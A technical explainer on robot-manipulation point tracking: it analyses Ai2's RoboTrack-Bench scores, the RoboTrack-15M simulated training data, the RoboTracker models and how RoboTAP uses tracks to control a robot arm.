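CoWTracker would fall by more than 4 AJ even if no scene became harder. It actually scored 63.9, which would leave about 2 AJ to be explained by clutter, viewpoints and other factors. If it scored only 80 on static points, the same calculation would give 68.4, leaving more than 4 AJ to explain.

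Weighting by the number of points only approximates AJ, because the final score is an average over videos. Vecerik and colleagues published separate RoboTAP scores for static and moving points, so the approximation can be checked. For the TAPIR tracker, it gives 59.0, and the true overall score was 59.6. For the older TAP-Net, it is off by 1.5. The approximation is accurate enough to show that the effect is large, but not to split a drop of 6.6 AJ precisely.

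The same breakdown gives a less arbitrary estimate than the invented 90. If a tracker's scores on static and moving points differed as much as TAPIR's, the change in points would lower its overall score by about 5 AJ. With the smallest gap among the four trackers that Vecerik and colleagues tested, 16.6 AJ for PIPs, the drop would be about 3 AJ. Ai2 found drops of 3.0 to 6.6 AJ, so the change in points could explain most of the drop for many trackers if newer trackers have a similar gap.

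Neither explanation easily accounts for the offline CoTracker3, whose score rose slightly. If static points are easier for it too, the loss of most of them should have lowered its score by a few AJ. To score higher anyway, it must have done better on the moving points in RoboTrack-Bench than on those in RoboTAP, which doesn't fit the idea that the new scenes are harder for every tracker.

The best explanation may be that this version did unusually badly on RoboTAP. When Karaev and colleagues trained it on real video, its score rose by 4.8 AJ on RoboTAP but by no more than 1.2 on the other three sets, so RoboTAP seems to be especially hard for the Kubric-only model. A lack of real training video can't fully explain this, though. TAPNext was also trained only on simulated video, and its score of 55.1 on RoboTrack-Bench is 5.0 below the RoboTAP score its developers reported.

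Viewpoint is a less likely cause of the overall drop. On RoboTAP, TAPIR scored 72.1 with a fixed camera and 52.0 with a moving one, so moving cameras do seem much harder. But a moving wrist camera recorded 61% of RoboTAP's clips, while only 36% of RoboTrack-Bench's clips are first-person. If camera motion were the main difficulty, RoboTrack-Bench should have been easier than RoboTAP.

Much of TAPIR's 20-point AJ gap between fixed-camera and moving-camera videos also reflects the share of static points in each. In RoboTAP, about 65% of points are static in the fixed-camera videos, compared with 15% in the moving-camera videos. Weighting TAPIR's overall scores for static and moving points by these shares gives about 68 AJ for fixed cameras and 53 for moving ones, so the mix of points alone would produce roughly 15 of the 20 points.

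RoboTrack-Bench's clips are somewhat shorter on average than RoboTAP's, which should help a tracker like TAPNext that gets worse as a clip goes on. Average clip length therefore doesn't explain the drop either.

Breaking down Ai2's scores by point type would help considerably in showing whether the new scenes are harder. The labels on RoboTrack-Bench's tracks make this possible, but Ai2 describes it as future analysis. If CoWTracker scored about 65 on the moving points of both test sets, there would be little reason to think the new scenes were harder. A score several AJ lower on RoboTrack-Bench's moving points would make Ai2's explanation much more convincing.

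The lower score is useful to someone building a robot whichever explanation is right, because moving points matter most in manipulation. But the fix depends on the cause. More varied training scenes would make sense if clutter is the problem, while a tracker that struggles with motion itself might need training clips with more movement.

### Finding points again after occlusion

ITTO, a test set that Demler and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, gives separate evidence that real scenes are difficult for point trackers. The researchers broke down leading trackers' results by type of motion and found that the trackers struggled, most of all with finding a point again after it had been hidden.

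This finding is more useful than a lower average because it identifies a particular failure. The failure matters for manipulation, where a gripper routinely covers the object it is about to move. But ITTO is not limited to robots, so its results don't show how often the failure would disrupt a robot's work.

The same failure could lower scores on RoboTrack-Bench, where 39% of the points disappear and later return. But almost equal shares of points in RoboTAP and RoboTrack-Bench are hidden at least once, so the failure would explain why scores are lower than on RoboTAP only if occlusions in RoboTrack-Bench last longer or hide points that are harder to recognize when they return.

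TAPNext and the Kubric-only offline CoTracker3 are almost level on RoboTAP, at 60.1 and 59.9 according to their developers, but CoTracker3 is 4.7 AJ ahead on RoboTrack-Bench. Longer or more difficult occlusions in RoboTrack-Bench could explain the gap, because CoTracker3 can use later frames to work out where a hidden point went and TAPNext can't. A few very long clips could also explain it, because TAPNext loses points over time even when they stay in view. RoboTrack-Bench's labels record when each point is hidden, so researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing scores just before a point disappears with scores just after it returns.

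## RoboTrack-15M: training tracks from simulated homes

RoboTrack-15M is a training set of simulated videos in which robots handle objects in homes. It has 3,000 videos from 300 homes, with 5,000 tracks per video and 15 million tracks in all, according to Ai2, as quoted in らぼまる's *RoboTrack-Bench、主要トラッカーは既存より3.0〜6.6AJ低い* (2026), a Japanese news item. This data should help if trackers do worse on RoboTrack-Bench because they trained on too few cluttered rooms and gripped objects.

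The 15 million tracks are less varied than a reader might expect, because the 5,000 tracks in each video share one room, one camera and one robot movement, and many lie on the same few surfaces. The numbers of videos and homes are a better guide to how much a tracker can learn from the set.

### Why trackers learn from simulated video

People can't label enough points to train a tracker. TAP-Vid's annotators took about 3.3 hours to label 30 points. At that pace, 5,000 points would take 550 hours, and 15 million would take 1.65 million hours, or about 800 years of full-time work for one person. Vecerik and colleagues collected fewer tracks for all of RoboTAP than three RoboTrack-15M videos contain. *EgoPoints* (2024), a test set of first-person kitchen videos, has only sparse labels because labeling is so laborious.

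A program can instead calculate the labels from the object positions in a simulator, as with RGB-Stacking. *RoboInF* (2026), a simulated benchmark of how faithfully robots follow instructions, gets its geometric labels this way, without estimating them from video or checking them manually. The method also works on plain surfaces, where human annotators can't follow points.

### MolmoSpaces and the robots' movements

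Ai2 made RoboTrack-15M by extending MolmoSpaces, its simulation system for robot learning. Park reports that Ai2 also released the code that generates the data. *MolmoSpaces* (Kim, Pumacay and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of more than 230,000 indoor scenes and 130,000 object models, including 48,000 objects that a robot can manipulate. Some scenes are hand-designed single rooms. Others are computer-generated houses with up to ten rooms, or places such as museums and cat cafes that a language model helped lay out. The collection also includes 42 million grasps, which are gripper positions that held an object firmly in simulated tests.

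A physics engine, such as MuJoCo, calculates how objects move when something touches them. Ai2's earlier simulators used a shortcut that Ai2's *MolmoSpaces, an open ecosystem for embodied AI* (2026) calls "magic grasps", which counted an object as grasped once it entered a sphere around the gripper. Realistic contact matters for tracking because it determines which part of an object the fingers cover and whether the object slips or tilts. Kim and colleagues also let each scene settle for about 20 simulated seconds and removed objects that kept jittering, because their tracks would have shaken unrealistically.

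Ai2 says the tracks come from simulated manipulation trajectories, recordings of how a robot and the objects around it move during a task. They most likely come from MolmoBot-Engine, which Ai2 built on MolmoSpaces to train its MolmoBot robot-control models, although this is an inference. According to *MolmoB0T* (2026), the technical report on those models, scripted planners control the robots. A planner picks a grasp, checks that it is feasible, carries out each stage of the task, and tries again if something goes wrong. The program also varies the lighting, surface textures, friction, starting positions and cameras. If RoboTrack-15M uses these recordings, its videos may show missed grasps and second attempts as well as smooth movements.

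RoboTrack-15M uses about one in 770 of the scenes in MolmoSpaces. By contrast, Ai2's *MolmoBot* (2026) reports more than 94,000 environments in the data for the robot-control models, and *MolmoB0T* credits their success on real robots to the scale and variety of that data. Trackers might also benefit from more homes with fewer tracks in each. Ai2 could test this by varying the number of homes while keeping the total number of tracks fixed.

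### How a program computes a track

The general method has four steps:

1. Pick a point on an object's surface and store its position relative to the object.
2. In each frame, move the point with the object, using the object's pose.
3. Project the point through the camera to find its position in the image.
4. Compare the point's depth, meaning its distance in front of the camera, with the depth of the nearest surface at that pixel. If another surface is nearer, mark the point as hidden.

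Ai2 confirms that it computes the tracks from simulated trajectories, and Kim and colleagues confirm that MolmoSpaces can supply the object poses, calibrated cameras and depth images the method needs. *RoboInF* also produces its image tracks by projecting recorded 3D points. The methods given here for choosing points and deciding visibility are general practice, and Ai2's code may handle these steps differently.

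Steps 2 and 3 come down to a short calculation:

$$\begin{pmatrix} X \\ Y \\ Z \end{pmatrix} = R\,p + t, \qquad u = 128 + f\,\frac{X}{Z}, \qquad v = 128 + f\,\frac{Y}{Z}$$

Here p is the point's position relative to the object's centre, and R and t are the object's orientation and position relative to the camera. X, Y and Z are the point's distances to the right of, below and in front of the camera. The focal length f sets how strongly the camera magnifies, and (128, 128) is the centre of a 256 by 256 image.

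Suppose f is 200 pixels and the object is a mug 10 centimetres across. The chosen point is on the side facing the camera, 5 centimetres in front of the mug's centre. Between two frames, a gripper lifts the mug, brings it closer to the camera and turns it by about 37 degrees. One of the gripper's fingers now covers the point. Distances in the table are in metres.

| | Frame 1 | Frame 2 |
|---|---|---|
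| Mug's centre, relative to the camera | (0.10, 0.05, 1.05) | (−0.03, −0.04, 0.84) |
| Point, relative to the mug's centre | (0, 0, −0.05) | (0.03, 0, −0.04) |
| Point, relative to the camera | (0.10, 0.05, 1.00) | (0, −0.04, 0.80) |
| Position in the image (pixels) | (148, 138) | (128, 118) |
| Depth of the nearest surface at that pixel | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Label | Visible | Hidden |

In frame 1, the nearest surface is at the same depth as the point, so the point is visible. In frame 2, the point is 0.80 metres away but the nearest surface, the finger, is at 0.78 metres, so the point is hidden. The program still has the point's exact position behind the finger. TAP-Vid's scoring ignores that position, but developers can use it to train a tracker to estimate where hidden points are.

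The same calculation works when the camera moves, because it uses the mug's pose relative to the camera. It also works for a cupboard door, which has its own pose as it swings on its hinge.

The depth comparison needs some tolerance, because a depth image has only one value per pixel and the point rarely falls at a pixel's centre. Too much tolerance causes errors when a gripper presses against the surface it hides. A tolerance of 1 centimetre would detect the finger in this example, which is 2 centimetres nearer than the point, but it would miss a fingertip only 5 millimetres thick and wrongly label the point visible. A program can avoid this by also checking which object appears at the pixel. If it is the finger rather than the mug, the point is hidden.

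### How the videos differ from Kubric

In Kubric's short clips of falling objects, gravity and collisions drive the motion. A robot may instead hold a mug still, lift it slowly, turn it and put it down again, while most of the room stays where it is.

Kubric's scenes place unrelated objects together in front of a photographed background, whereas MolmoSpaces has furnished rooms. The hand-designed rooms average about 30 objects each, and the simpler computer-generated houses average about 72. A tracker training on these rooms has to distinguish a point on a mug from similar points on the dishes around it.

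Doersch and colleagues used a version of Kubric in which the camera moves but keeps pointing at the middle of the scene. The developers of TAPIR made another version in which the camera pans. MolmoSpaces can film from a robot's wrist or from a camera separate from the robot. In wrist video, the gripper stays almost still in the image while the room moves past.

For manipulation, the biggest difference from Kubric is probably the gripper. Objects in Kubric hide each other, but no gripper closes around them. When a robot holds a mug, its fingers cover part of the mug and move with it, so a tracker that relies heavily on motion could slip from the mug to a finger. Simulated manipulation provides many correctly labelled examples of this.

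Kubric is still useful because its tumbling objects turn faster and less predictably than most objects in a gripper. Ai2 trained RoboTracker-Warp further on both Kubric and RoboTrack-15M, and this training accounted for 1.2 AJ of the model's improvement. In *SynthVerse*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) also offer a large and varied simulated dataset, arguing that a shortage of high-quality data is holding point tracking back.

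### Simulated labels or pseudo-labels?

The main alternative, used for CoTracker3 and BootsTAPNext, is to train on pseudo-labels for real video. This avoids the artificial look of simulated images, but the labels include the labelling model's mistakes. Simulated labels are exact apart from small errors in the visibility test.

The artificial look could be a serious problem. *DriveTrack* (2024), which automatically generated a billion tracks for 24 hours of real driving video, reports that trackers' accuracy depends strongly on the texture and lighting around a point. Both are hard to simulate convincingly. In a table comparing simulators, Kim and colleagues give MolmoSpaces a full tick for realistic physics but only a bracketed tick for realistic rendering.

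MolmoBot provides some evidence that images from MolmoSpaces are realistic enough to be useful. It trained on no real robot data but succeeded in 79.2% of real pick-and-place trials, compared with 39.2% for π0.5, a leading model trained on real demonstrations. However, MolmoBot started from a vision-language model (a general-purpose model that takes images and text as input) that had already trained on a large collection of images. Its developers froze the part that processes images so that it would not adapt to quirks of the simulation. A robot can also pick up a mug without locating any spot on it to within a pixel, so MolmoBot's success doesn't show that simulated images are good enough for precise tracking.

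Pseudo-labels are least reliable where current trackers are weak. Ai2's *MolmoMotion* (2026), a paper on a motion-prediction model, notes that raw tracks from real video contain depth and tracking errors and need filtering. If a labelling model's track jumps from a mug to the finger holding it, a tracker trained on that label learns the same error. Filtering can remove the bad track, but it may also remove many of the difficult cases that would be most useful for training a new tracker. A simulated track stays correct however long the finger covers the point.

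Newer pipelines try to repair such errors. *Tracking Any Point with Agentic Visual Reasoning* (2026) introduces EgoTAP-4D, a set of 5,399 real videos totalling 297 hours. Its automatic labels combine 3D geometry with a point tracker, and a vision-language model reconnects broken tracks. EgoTAP-4D includes 1,659 recordings from Ego-Exo4D, which is also one of RoboTrack-Bench's sources. Anyone who trains on EgoTAP-4D and tests on RoboTrack-Bench should check that no recording appears in both, a problem that simulated training videos avoid.

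Developers can also combine the two kinds of label, as Karaev and colleagues did, and could add RoboTrack-15M to the simulated first stage of training. A tracker might learn about grippers and long occlusions from exact labels, then adapt to real textures and lighting. Developers would need to test the order and proportions, since further training on real video helped TAPNext on real robots but hurt it on simulated blocks.

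### What the simulation leaves out

Robots in MolmoSpaces manipulate objects that are either rigid, like a mug, or articulated, like a drawer or a hinged door. Cloth is neither and has no single pose, so the simulator would also have to record its changing shape.

Liquids and transparent objects matter less here, because TAP-Vid's definition of point tracking excludes points on them. A drinking glass could still cause wrong labels for objects seen through it. If the depth image records the surface of the glass, the depth test will mark a spoon inside as hidden even though it is visible.

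Kim and colleagues list a Franka arm, a two-armed mobile robot called RB-Y1 and free-floating grippers among the robots in MolmoSpaces. They don't list human hands or the YAM, SO-100 and EVA robots that appear in RoboTrack-Bench, though Ai2 may have added some of these for RoboTrack-15M. The simulated Franka has the same gripper and camera settings as the real robots in DROID, which supplied more than half of RoboTrack-Bench's clips. Training on RoboTrack-15M may therefore help most on those clips. Separate scores for each source would show whether it also helps with human hands and other robots.

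## RoboTracker and RoboTracker-Warp: the two trained models

Ai2 used RoboTrack-15M to train two existing trackers further, turning AllTracker into RoboTracker and CoWTracker into RoboTracker-Warp. Both scored higher than the originals, but the gains are small compared with the drops in score between RoboTAP and RoboTrack-Bench. RoboTracker-Warp gained 2.1 AJ, of which 1.2 came from RoboTrack-15M.

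Both base models track every pixel of a chosen query frame through the rest of the video. They differ mainly in how they compare the query frame with the other frames, which determines how finely they can process an image.

### AllTracker: a table of similarities

AllTracker matches the query frame directly with every other frame, which avoids the drift of chained flow. The difficulty is that two frames far apart can look very different, because an object has turned or the light has changed. Harley and colleagues therefore made AllTracker solve 16 frames together, so that easy frames can help with hard ones. It works in five steps:

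1. An image network turns each frame into a grid with one cell for every 8 by 8 pixels. Each cell holds 256 numbers, called features, that describe how that part of the image looks.
2. The tracker compares every cell of the query frame with every cell of the other frames. It multiplies the two lists of features number by number and adds up the products, so a high total means that the cells look alike. The totals form a large table, known as a cost volume. The tracker also makes four coarser versions of it.
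3. The tracker starts by assuming that nothing has moved. For each query cell, it looks up the similarities around its current estimate, in a 9 by 9 patch at each of the five scales.
4. A second network uses these 405 similarities to correct the cell's position, its visibility and a confidence score. Some layers pass information between neighbouring cells, and others pass it between the 16 frames. The tracker carries out steps 3 and 4 four times.
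5. A final layer enlarges the results to full resolution, so that every pixel has its own track.

If a gripper finger covers a pipette tip in frames 6 to 9, the table contains no good match for the tip in those frames. But the layers that connect frames can use the tip's positions in frames 5 and 10, and the layers that connect cells can use the part of the pipette that is still visible.

For longer videos, AllTracker moves its 16-frame window forward eight frames at a time and starts each new window from its previous estimates. If a point stays hidden for a whole window, the tracker has no view of it to work from. Harley and colleagues list the window's length as a limitation and suggest that a longer window could handle longer occlusions.

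The model has only 16.5 million parameters and is fast enough for live video. In a streaming test, it processed 57.9 frames per second at 512 by 512 pixels. Its average position accuracy over nine test sets was 62.6 when streaming and 66.1 normally.

### CoWTracker: warping instead of a table

Halving the spacing between grid cells gives four times as many cells and 16 times as many pairs to compare in the similarity table. In *CoWTracker*, Lai, Insafutdinov and colleagues (2026) calculated the memory needed for a 100-frame video at 384 by 512 pixels. Their alternative to the table stores only two sets of features, one from the query frame and one from the other frames.

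| Grid spacing (pixels) | Cells per frame | Similarity table (GB) | Pairs of features (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 768 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 8 | 3,072 | 2.30 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 12,288 | 37.4 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 49,152 | 597.7 | 4.69 |

AllTracker uses a spacing of 8 pixels, so a thin pipette tip may share a cell with the bench behind it. A spacing of 2 pixels would separate them better, but the table would need almost 600 GB, and Harley and colleagues trained AllTracker on GPUs with 40 GB each. CoWTracker has no table, so it can use the 2-pixel spacing.

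It relies instead on warping, which Lai and colleagues adapted from an optical flow method called WAFT. For each point p in the query frame, CoWTracker fetches the features at that point's estimated position in frame t:

$$G_t(p) = F_t\big(p + u_t(p)\big)$$

Here F holds the features of frame t, u is the estimated movement of the point since the query frame, and G holds the fetched features. Fetching features for every point rearranges, or warps, frame t to line up with the query frame. If the estimates are right, the fetched features match the query features wherever the points are visible. Where they don't match, a network corrects the estimates and the tracker fetches again, for five rounds in all.

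CoWTracker looks in only one place per round for each point, but it can still find a point that has moved because its network is a transformer, which can pass information between distant positions. Suppose the pipette tip is at (100, 80) in the query frame and at (112, 74) in frame 40. The tracker first estimates that nothing moved, so it fetches features from (100, 80) in frame 40, where there is only bench. It does the same for every other point, so together the fetched features are a copy of frame 40. The transformer can find the tip's features in that copy, 12 pixels to the right and 6 pixels up, and shift the estimate. Later rounds then start much closer to the tip.

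Lai and colleagues tested how much each part contributes by changing it and measuring position accuracy (δavg). The full model scored 83.4 on RoboTAP. The score fell to 73.8 without warping, 72.6 without the layers that connect frames, and 79.4 with one round of correction instead of five.

Widening the grid spacing from 2 pixels to 8 lowered the score by 3.4 points on DAVIS but by only 1.1 on RoboTAP, which consists of robot video. The choice of image network mattered much more. CoWTracker gets its features from VGGT, a large network that had already learned to represent scenes in 3D. With the simpler image network from CoTracker, its RoboTAP score was only 68.3.

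CoWTracker's accuracy could come from warping or from VGGT. Lai and colleagues combined VGGT with AllTracker's matching method and got 80.6 on RoboTAP, which suggests that warping adds almost 3 points. However, they list the ordinary AllTracker at 81.5 when trained on the same Kubric data. Since AllTracker's method did worse with VGGT, the stronger image network, than with its own, the method may not have been at its best in the combined version, and the true advantage of warping could be smaller.

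VGGT is also slow on long videos because its computing time grows with the square of the number of frames. CoWTracker took 10.9 seconds to process 200 frames on an H100 GPU, and VGGT took up 7.9 of those seconds. Lai and colleagues report that splitting a long video into chunks saves much of this time and lowers accuracy by only about 1%.

*TrackEverything* (Harley, 2026), by AllTracker's lead author, also replaces the similarity table with sampled features. This 3D tracker merges repeated views of the same surface, so its memory use depends on how much of a scene is new rather than on the video's length. It can track all visible points through more than 1,000 frames within 40 GB of memory.

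### How Ai2 trained its versions

The two base models had very different training before Ai2 began:

| | AllTracker | CoWTracker |
|---|---|---|
| Ai2's version | RoboTracker | RoboTracker-Warp |
| Image network | ConvNeXt-Tiny | VGGT |
| Grid spacing | 8 pixels | 2 pixels |
| Rounds of correction | 4 | 5 |
| Training data | Kubric, then a mix of tracking and optical flow datasets | Kubric only |
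| Training steps | 200,000, then 400,000 | 50,000 |

The step counts are not directly comparable, because the two teams may have used different numbers of clips per step. CoWTracker's training used 32 clips per step, or about 1.6 million in total, counting repeats. Each clip had up to 16 frames at 336 by 560 pixels. Harley and colleagues trained AllTracker on eight A100 GPUs.

Ai2 describes RoboTracker as AllTracker fine-tuned with Ai2's techniques and data. RoboTracker-Warp had further training on Kubric and RoboTrack-15M. According to Park, Ai2 also released its training code, so other groups can repeat the training or try a different mix of data.

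RoboTrack-15M suits these base models well because they estimate a track for every pixel in the query frame. One pass over a video can therefore be checked against thousands of labelled tracks. A tracker that handles only a few points at a time would need many passes to use the same labels.

Simulation also supplies the positions of hidden points, which both base models learn from. AllTracker's training penalizes position errors on hidden points one fifth as heavily as errors on visible ones. Training on hidden points may help a tracker stay close to a pipette tip behind a finger and find it when it reappears. If Ai2 kept this part of the training, its robot videos would give the trackers many examples of hidden points.

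Lai and colleagues had noted that CoWTracker was trained only on simulated video, and proposed adding real footage to prepare it for lighting and image noise that are hard to simulate. Ai2 instead added more simulated video, with content closer to the intended use.

### Scores against the base models

CoWTracker was already the stronger base model. Lai and colleagues report these AJ scores on the four older test sets:

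| Tracker | RoboTAP | RGB-Stacking | DAVIS | Kinetics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllTracker, Kubric only | 70.1 | 80.7 | 61.9 | 59.3 |
| AllTracker | 71.9 | 81.1 | 63.3 | 59.1 |
| CoWTracker | 73.2 | 85.4 | 65.5 | 60.9 |

CoWTracker also predicted visibility more accurately, with an occlusion accuracy of 94.7 on RoboTAP compared with 92.8 for AllTracker. Lai and colleagues suspect that reducing two sets of features to a single similarity score discards details that help show whether a point is hidden.

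The paper's CoTracker3 scores on RoboTAP are not usable because they are identical to its CoTracker3 scores on Kinetics. This looks like a copying error, since CoTracker3's developers reported RoboTAP scores about 10 AJ points higher.

Ai2 reports that both of its models raised average AJ across the three robotics benchmarks, RoboTrack-Bench, RoboTAP and RGB-Stacking. RoboTracker-Warp had the best score of any tracker on four of the five benchmarks, which also include DAVIS and Kinetics. Ai2 doesn't name the exception in the introduction to its announcement.

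On RoboTrack-Bench with re-encoded Ego-Exo4D clips, AllTracker scored 62.64 AJ, and RoboTracker, the version Ai2 trained further, scored 63.47. CoWTracker, the other base model, scored 63.9 without any of Ai2's training. Switching from AllTracker to CoWTracker would therefore raise the score more than Ai2's training did.

CoWTracker's lead on RoboTrack-Bench is unlikely to come from the SEA-RAFT helper tracks used in making the labels. Any bias from those tracks would more likely favour AllTracker, which resembles SEA-RAFT.

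RoboTracker-Warp's gain can be judged only against Ai2's own test of CoWTracker. Ai2 measured CoWTracker at 70.5 AJ on RoboTAP, 2.7 below the 73.2 that Lai and colleagues report. That difference is larger than the whole gain from Ai2's training, so someone who compared RoboTracker-Warp's score with the published CoWTracker score could wrongly conclude that the training had made the tracker worse. The difference may come from the choice of query points. Harley and colleagues tested RoboTAP using only the points available in the first query frame of each video, and Lai and colleagues followed their procedure in at least part of their tests.

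### How much came from RoboTrack-15M?

A tracker can improve after fine-tuning simply because it has trained for longer. To measure what new data adds, researchers need a control run that gives a second copy of the base model the same amount of extra training on only the old data. If the model trained with the new data improves more than the control, the difference is much easier to credit to that data.

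Park reports that RoboTrack-15M accounted for 1.2 points of RoboTracker-Warp's 2.1-point gain. The other 0.9 came from further training on Kubric, which CoWTracker had already used.

CoWTracker apparently still had more to learn from Kubric after its original 50,000 steps. AllTracker had trained for longer and on many datasets, so it might gain less from both further training on old data and new scenes. That would fit RoboTracker's smaller gain of 0.83, compared with 2.1 for RoboTracker-Warp, but the 0.83 is for RoboTrack-Bench alone, so the two figures may not be comparable.

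The 2.1 is most likely an average over the three robotics benchmarks, since Ai2 uses that average to describe the models' improvement. The gains on the individual benchmarks could differ widely. RGB-Stacking has only 50 videos but would count as much as RoboTrack-Bench with its 307, and it is simulated, like the training data. For example, if RoboTracker-Warp had gained 4.5 AJ on RGB-Stacking and 0.9 on each of the two real-video sets, the average would still be 2.1. Ai2 does say that adding RoboTrack-15M improves tracking on real manipulation video. For a robot builder, the gain on the two real sets matters more than the average.

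The control run also doesn't show why RoboTrack-15M helped. The robots and grippers may have been responsible, or any varied set of new indoor scenes might have worked as well. AllTracker's results make the second explanation plausible. Its version trained on a broad mix of data, not designed for robot manipulation, scored 1.8 AJ higher on RoboTAP than its Kubric-only version, though part of that gain may have come from longer training. A fairer test would train one copy of CoWTracker on Kubric and RoboTrack-15M, and another on Kubric and an equally large simulated dataset without robots.

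### How large and how certain the gains are

CoWTracker scored 6.6 AJ lower on RoboTrack-Bench than on RoboTAP. RoboTracker-Warp's full gain of 2.1 AJ is about a third of that drop, and the 1.2 AJ gain from RoboTrack-15M is less than a fifth. If it gained 2.1 AJ on RoboTrack-Bench itself, RoboTracker-Warp would score about 66.0, which is 4.5 below CoWTracker's score on RoboTAP.

The training may not have narrowed the gap between the two benchmarks, since a tracker that improves equally on both has the same gap as before. Some of the gap also comes from RoboTAP's many static points, which training can't change. So the small gain doesn't show that RoboTrack-15M failed. An increase of 1.2 AJ from one added dataset is useful when the best trackers are only a few points apart, but most errors on RoboTrack-Bench remain.

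Gains this small could also be due to chance. How likely that is depends on how much the gain from AllTracker to RoboTracker varies from clip to clip. If its standard deviation across clips were 5 AJ, the average gain over 307 clips would have a standard error of about 0.3, and chance would be an unlikely explanation for a gain of 0.83. If the standard deviation were 10 AJ, the standard error would be about 0.6, and chance could quite easily produce a gain that large. Anyone can measure this variation, because both models' weights and the benchmark are public.

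That test would not account for randomness in training. Two copies of a tracker trained on the same data in different orders end up with slightly different scores. This matters most for the split between 1.2 and 0.9, which depends on the difference between separately trained models. Repeating each training run several times would show whether RoboTrack-15M contributed more than the extra Kubric training, but it would take much more computing than the clip-by-clip test.

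### Licences

Park reports that Ai2 released RoboTracker under Apache 2.0, which allows commercial use. RoboTracker-Warp, the more accurate model, is under a stricter licence, CC-BY-NC 4.0, which allows people to share and adapt it for noncommercial purposes if they give credit.

The base models' licences limit the terms under which Ai2 can release its own models. Harley and colleagues released AllTracker's weights under the MIT licence, which places few restrictions on derived models. RoboTracker-Warp builds on CoWTracker, which builds on VGGT, so Ai2 has to follow the licence terms of both.

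A university lab can use either model for research. A company can put RoboTracker in a robot it sells, but would need separate permission to do the same with RoboTracker-Warp. Using RoboTracker-Warp to label the training videos for such a robot would probably also count as commercial use, even if the tracker never ran on the robot.

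## From tracks to robot actions: the pipette experiment and other uses

Ai2 also tried its improved tracker on a real robot, where it helped guide pipette handling in wet-lab tasks (laboratory work with liquids). These tasks test the tracker's value better than its AJ score does, because robot builders care about a higher score only if it makes the robot work better.

In the introduction to its announcement, Ai2 presents the pipette experiment as a way to bring together the benchmark, the training data and the tracker. It doesn't name the robot there, give a success rate or compare the new tracker with another one. If a robot handles a pipette successfully, its tracker is good enough for that set-up. To show that the extra training helped, the same robot would also have to attempt the same tasks with the original tracker.

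The pipette experiment uses tracks as live feedback, so it needs a fast tracker. This may favour RoboTracker over the more accurate RoboTracker-Warp. RoboTracker's base model can track live video, while the base model of RoboTracker-Warp normally processes a whole video at once.

### How RoboTAP turns tracks into movement

RoboTAP is a robot-control method as well as a test set. Vecerik and colleagues designed it in 2023 to learn a task from a few demonstrations, using one camera on the robot's wrist and no depth measurements. It works in four steps:

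1. A person guides the arm through the task by hand, three to six times, while the camera records. Picking up an object and placing it somewhere takes about 30 seconds to demonstrate.
2. Software divides each recording into stages, which begin and end when the gripper opens or closes or when the force on the wrist changes.
3. For each stage, the software chooses the points that matter, called active points.
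4. The robot goes through the stages in order. In each one, it moves the arm until the active points reach the image positions they had in the demonstrations.

In the third step, the software looks for points that move in the camera's view during a stage and finish in the same place in every demonstration. Suppose the robot is holding a pipette and the next stage is to bring it to a tube in a rack. The rack starts in a different place in each demonstration, but it always ends just below the pipette tip in the camera's view. The gripper and pipette hardly move in the image, because the camera moves with them, so their points don't qualify.

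Some of these points are visible only from close up. To find others that work from further away, the software groups all the tracked points into rigid objects according to how they move. It then uses the points it has already chosen to vote for one of these objects, and takes up to 128 active points from that object.

A robot can't wait for later frames before it moves, so Vecerik and colleagues changed TAPIR to use only the current frame and earlier ones. This lowered its AJ on the RoboTAP test set by just 0.5.

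### A worked example

To choose a movement, the controller needs to know how each possible movement would shift the points in the image. RoboTAP uses this approximation:

$$\begin{pmatrix} \Delta u \\ \Delta v \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & -u & -v \\ 0 & 1 & -v & u \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} \Delta x \\ \Delta y \\ \Delta z \\ \Delta \theta \end{pmatrix}$$

Here u and v are a point's distances right of and below the image centre, in units of half the image's height. Δx, Δy and Δz are the object's movements right, down and away, as seen from the camera, and Δθ is its rotation in the image. The first two columns of the matrix shift every point equally. The third moves points towards the centre as the object moves away, and the fourth rotates them around the centre. Since the camera is on the gripper, the robot produces each effect by moving the gripper the opposite way.

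Suppose the active points are two marks on the tube rack:

| | Left mark | Right mark | Midpoint | Distance apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current position | (0.20, 0.10) | (0.36, 0.10) | (0.28, 0.10) | 0.16 |
| Wanted position | (−0.10, 0) | (0.10, 0) | (0, 0) | 0.20 |

The controller deals with the midpoint first. The rack has to move 0.28 to the left and 0.10 up in the image, so the gripper moves right and down. The marks also need to be further apart, so the gripper moves towards the rack. The line between the marks is already level, so the gripper doesn't turn.

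If the marks are really 4 centimetres apart and the camera has the 90-degree field of view that RoboTAP assumes, the gripper has to move 7 centimetres right, 2.5 down and 5 forward. The controller works without these distances because it has no depth measurement. It needs only roughly the right direction, and a manually tuned setting determines how fast the arm moves.

The robot repeats the calculation ten times a second. In an image 480 pixels high, the midpoint starts 67 pixels too far to the right. If each command removes half of the remaining error, the error falls to 34 pixels, then 17, 8, 4 and 2 within half a second. If the arm moves too far or someone nudges the rack, the next frame shows the new error and the next command reduces it. Vecerik and colleagues found that their robot could handle changes to the scene while it was working.

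This feedback also limits the harm from small random tracking errors, since an error to the left in one frame may be followed by one to the right. But it can't remove a constant error. If every track is 3 pixels too far left, the controller will stop when the *tracked* points are in the right place, and the rack will still be 3 pixels off. At a distance of 20 centimetres, 3 pixels is 2.5 millimetres. AJ doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of error.

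### How well RoboTAP worked

The results of a precision test fit this reasoning. Vecerik and colleagues demonstrated six times how to place a plastic gear on a target, then had the robot do it 30 times at each of three new target positions. For each position, the gear's average placement was 2.5 to 6.8 millimetres from the average in the demonstrations. The placements varied less from trial to trial, with a standard deviation of no more than 2 millimetres in either direction, so the robot was making nearly the same mistake each time. The test doesn't show whether the tracks, the camera or the grasp caused the error.

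Errors of several millimetres are acceptable when a robot puts an apple on a block of jelly, but not when it fits parts together. The robot was unreliable at two of the nine tasks the researchers tried. Pressing one LEGO brick onto another needed more precision, and when the robot stacked four objects, errors built up, so it often dropped the last one in the wrong place.

They didn't report success rates for these tasks, but they identified four causes of failure. The gripper sometimes hid the active points. An object could look so small from far away that the tracker couldn't match its points. The tracker could confuse similar objects, such as a tomato and a nearby red apple. The arm could also hit things, because the controller had no way to detect obstacles. In the first three cases, the tracker fails to find the right point, so the robot can't detect the error and feedback can't correct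 it. A better tracker might prevent some of these failures, but not the collisions.

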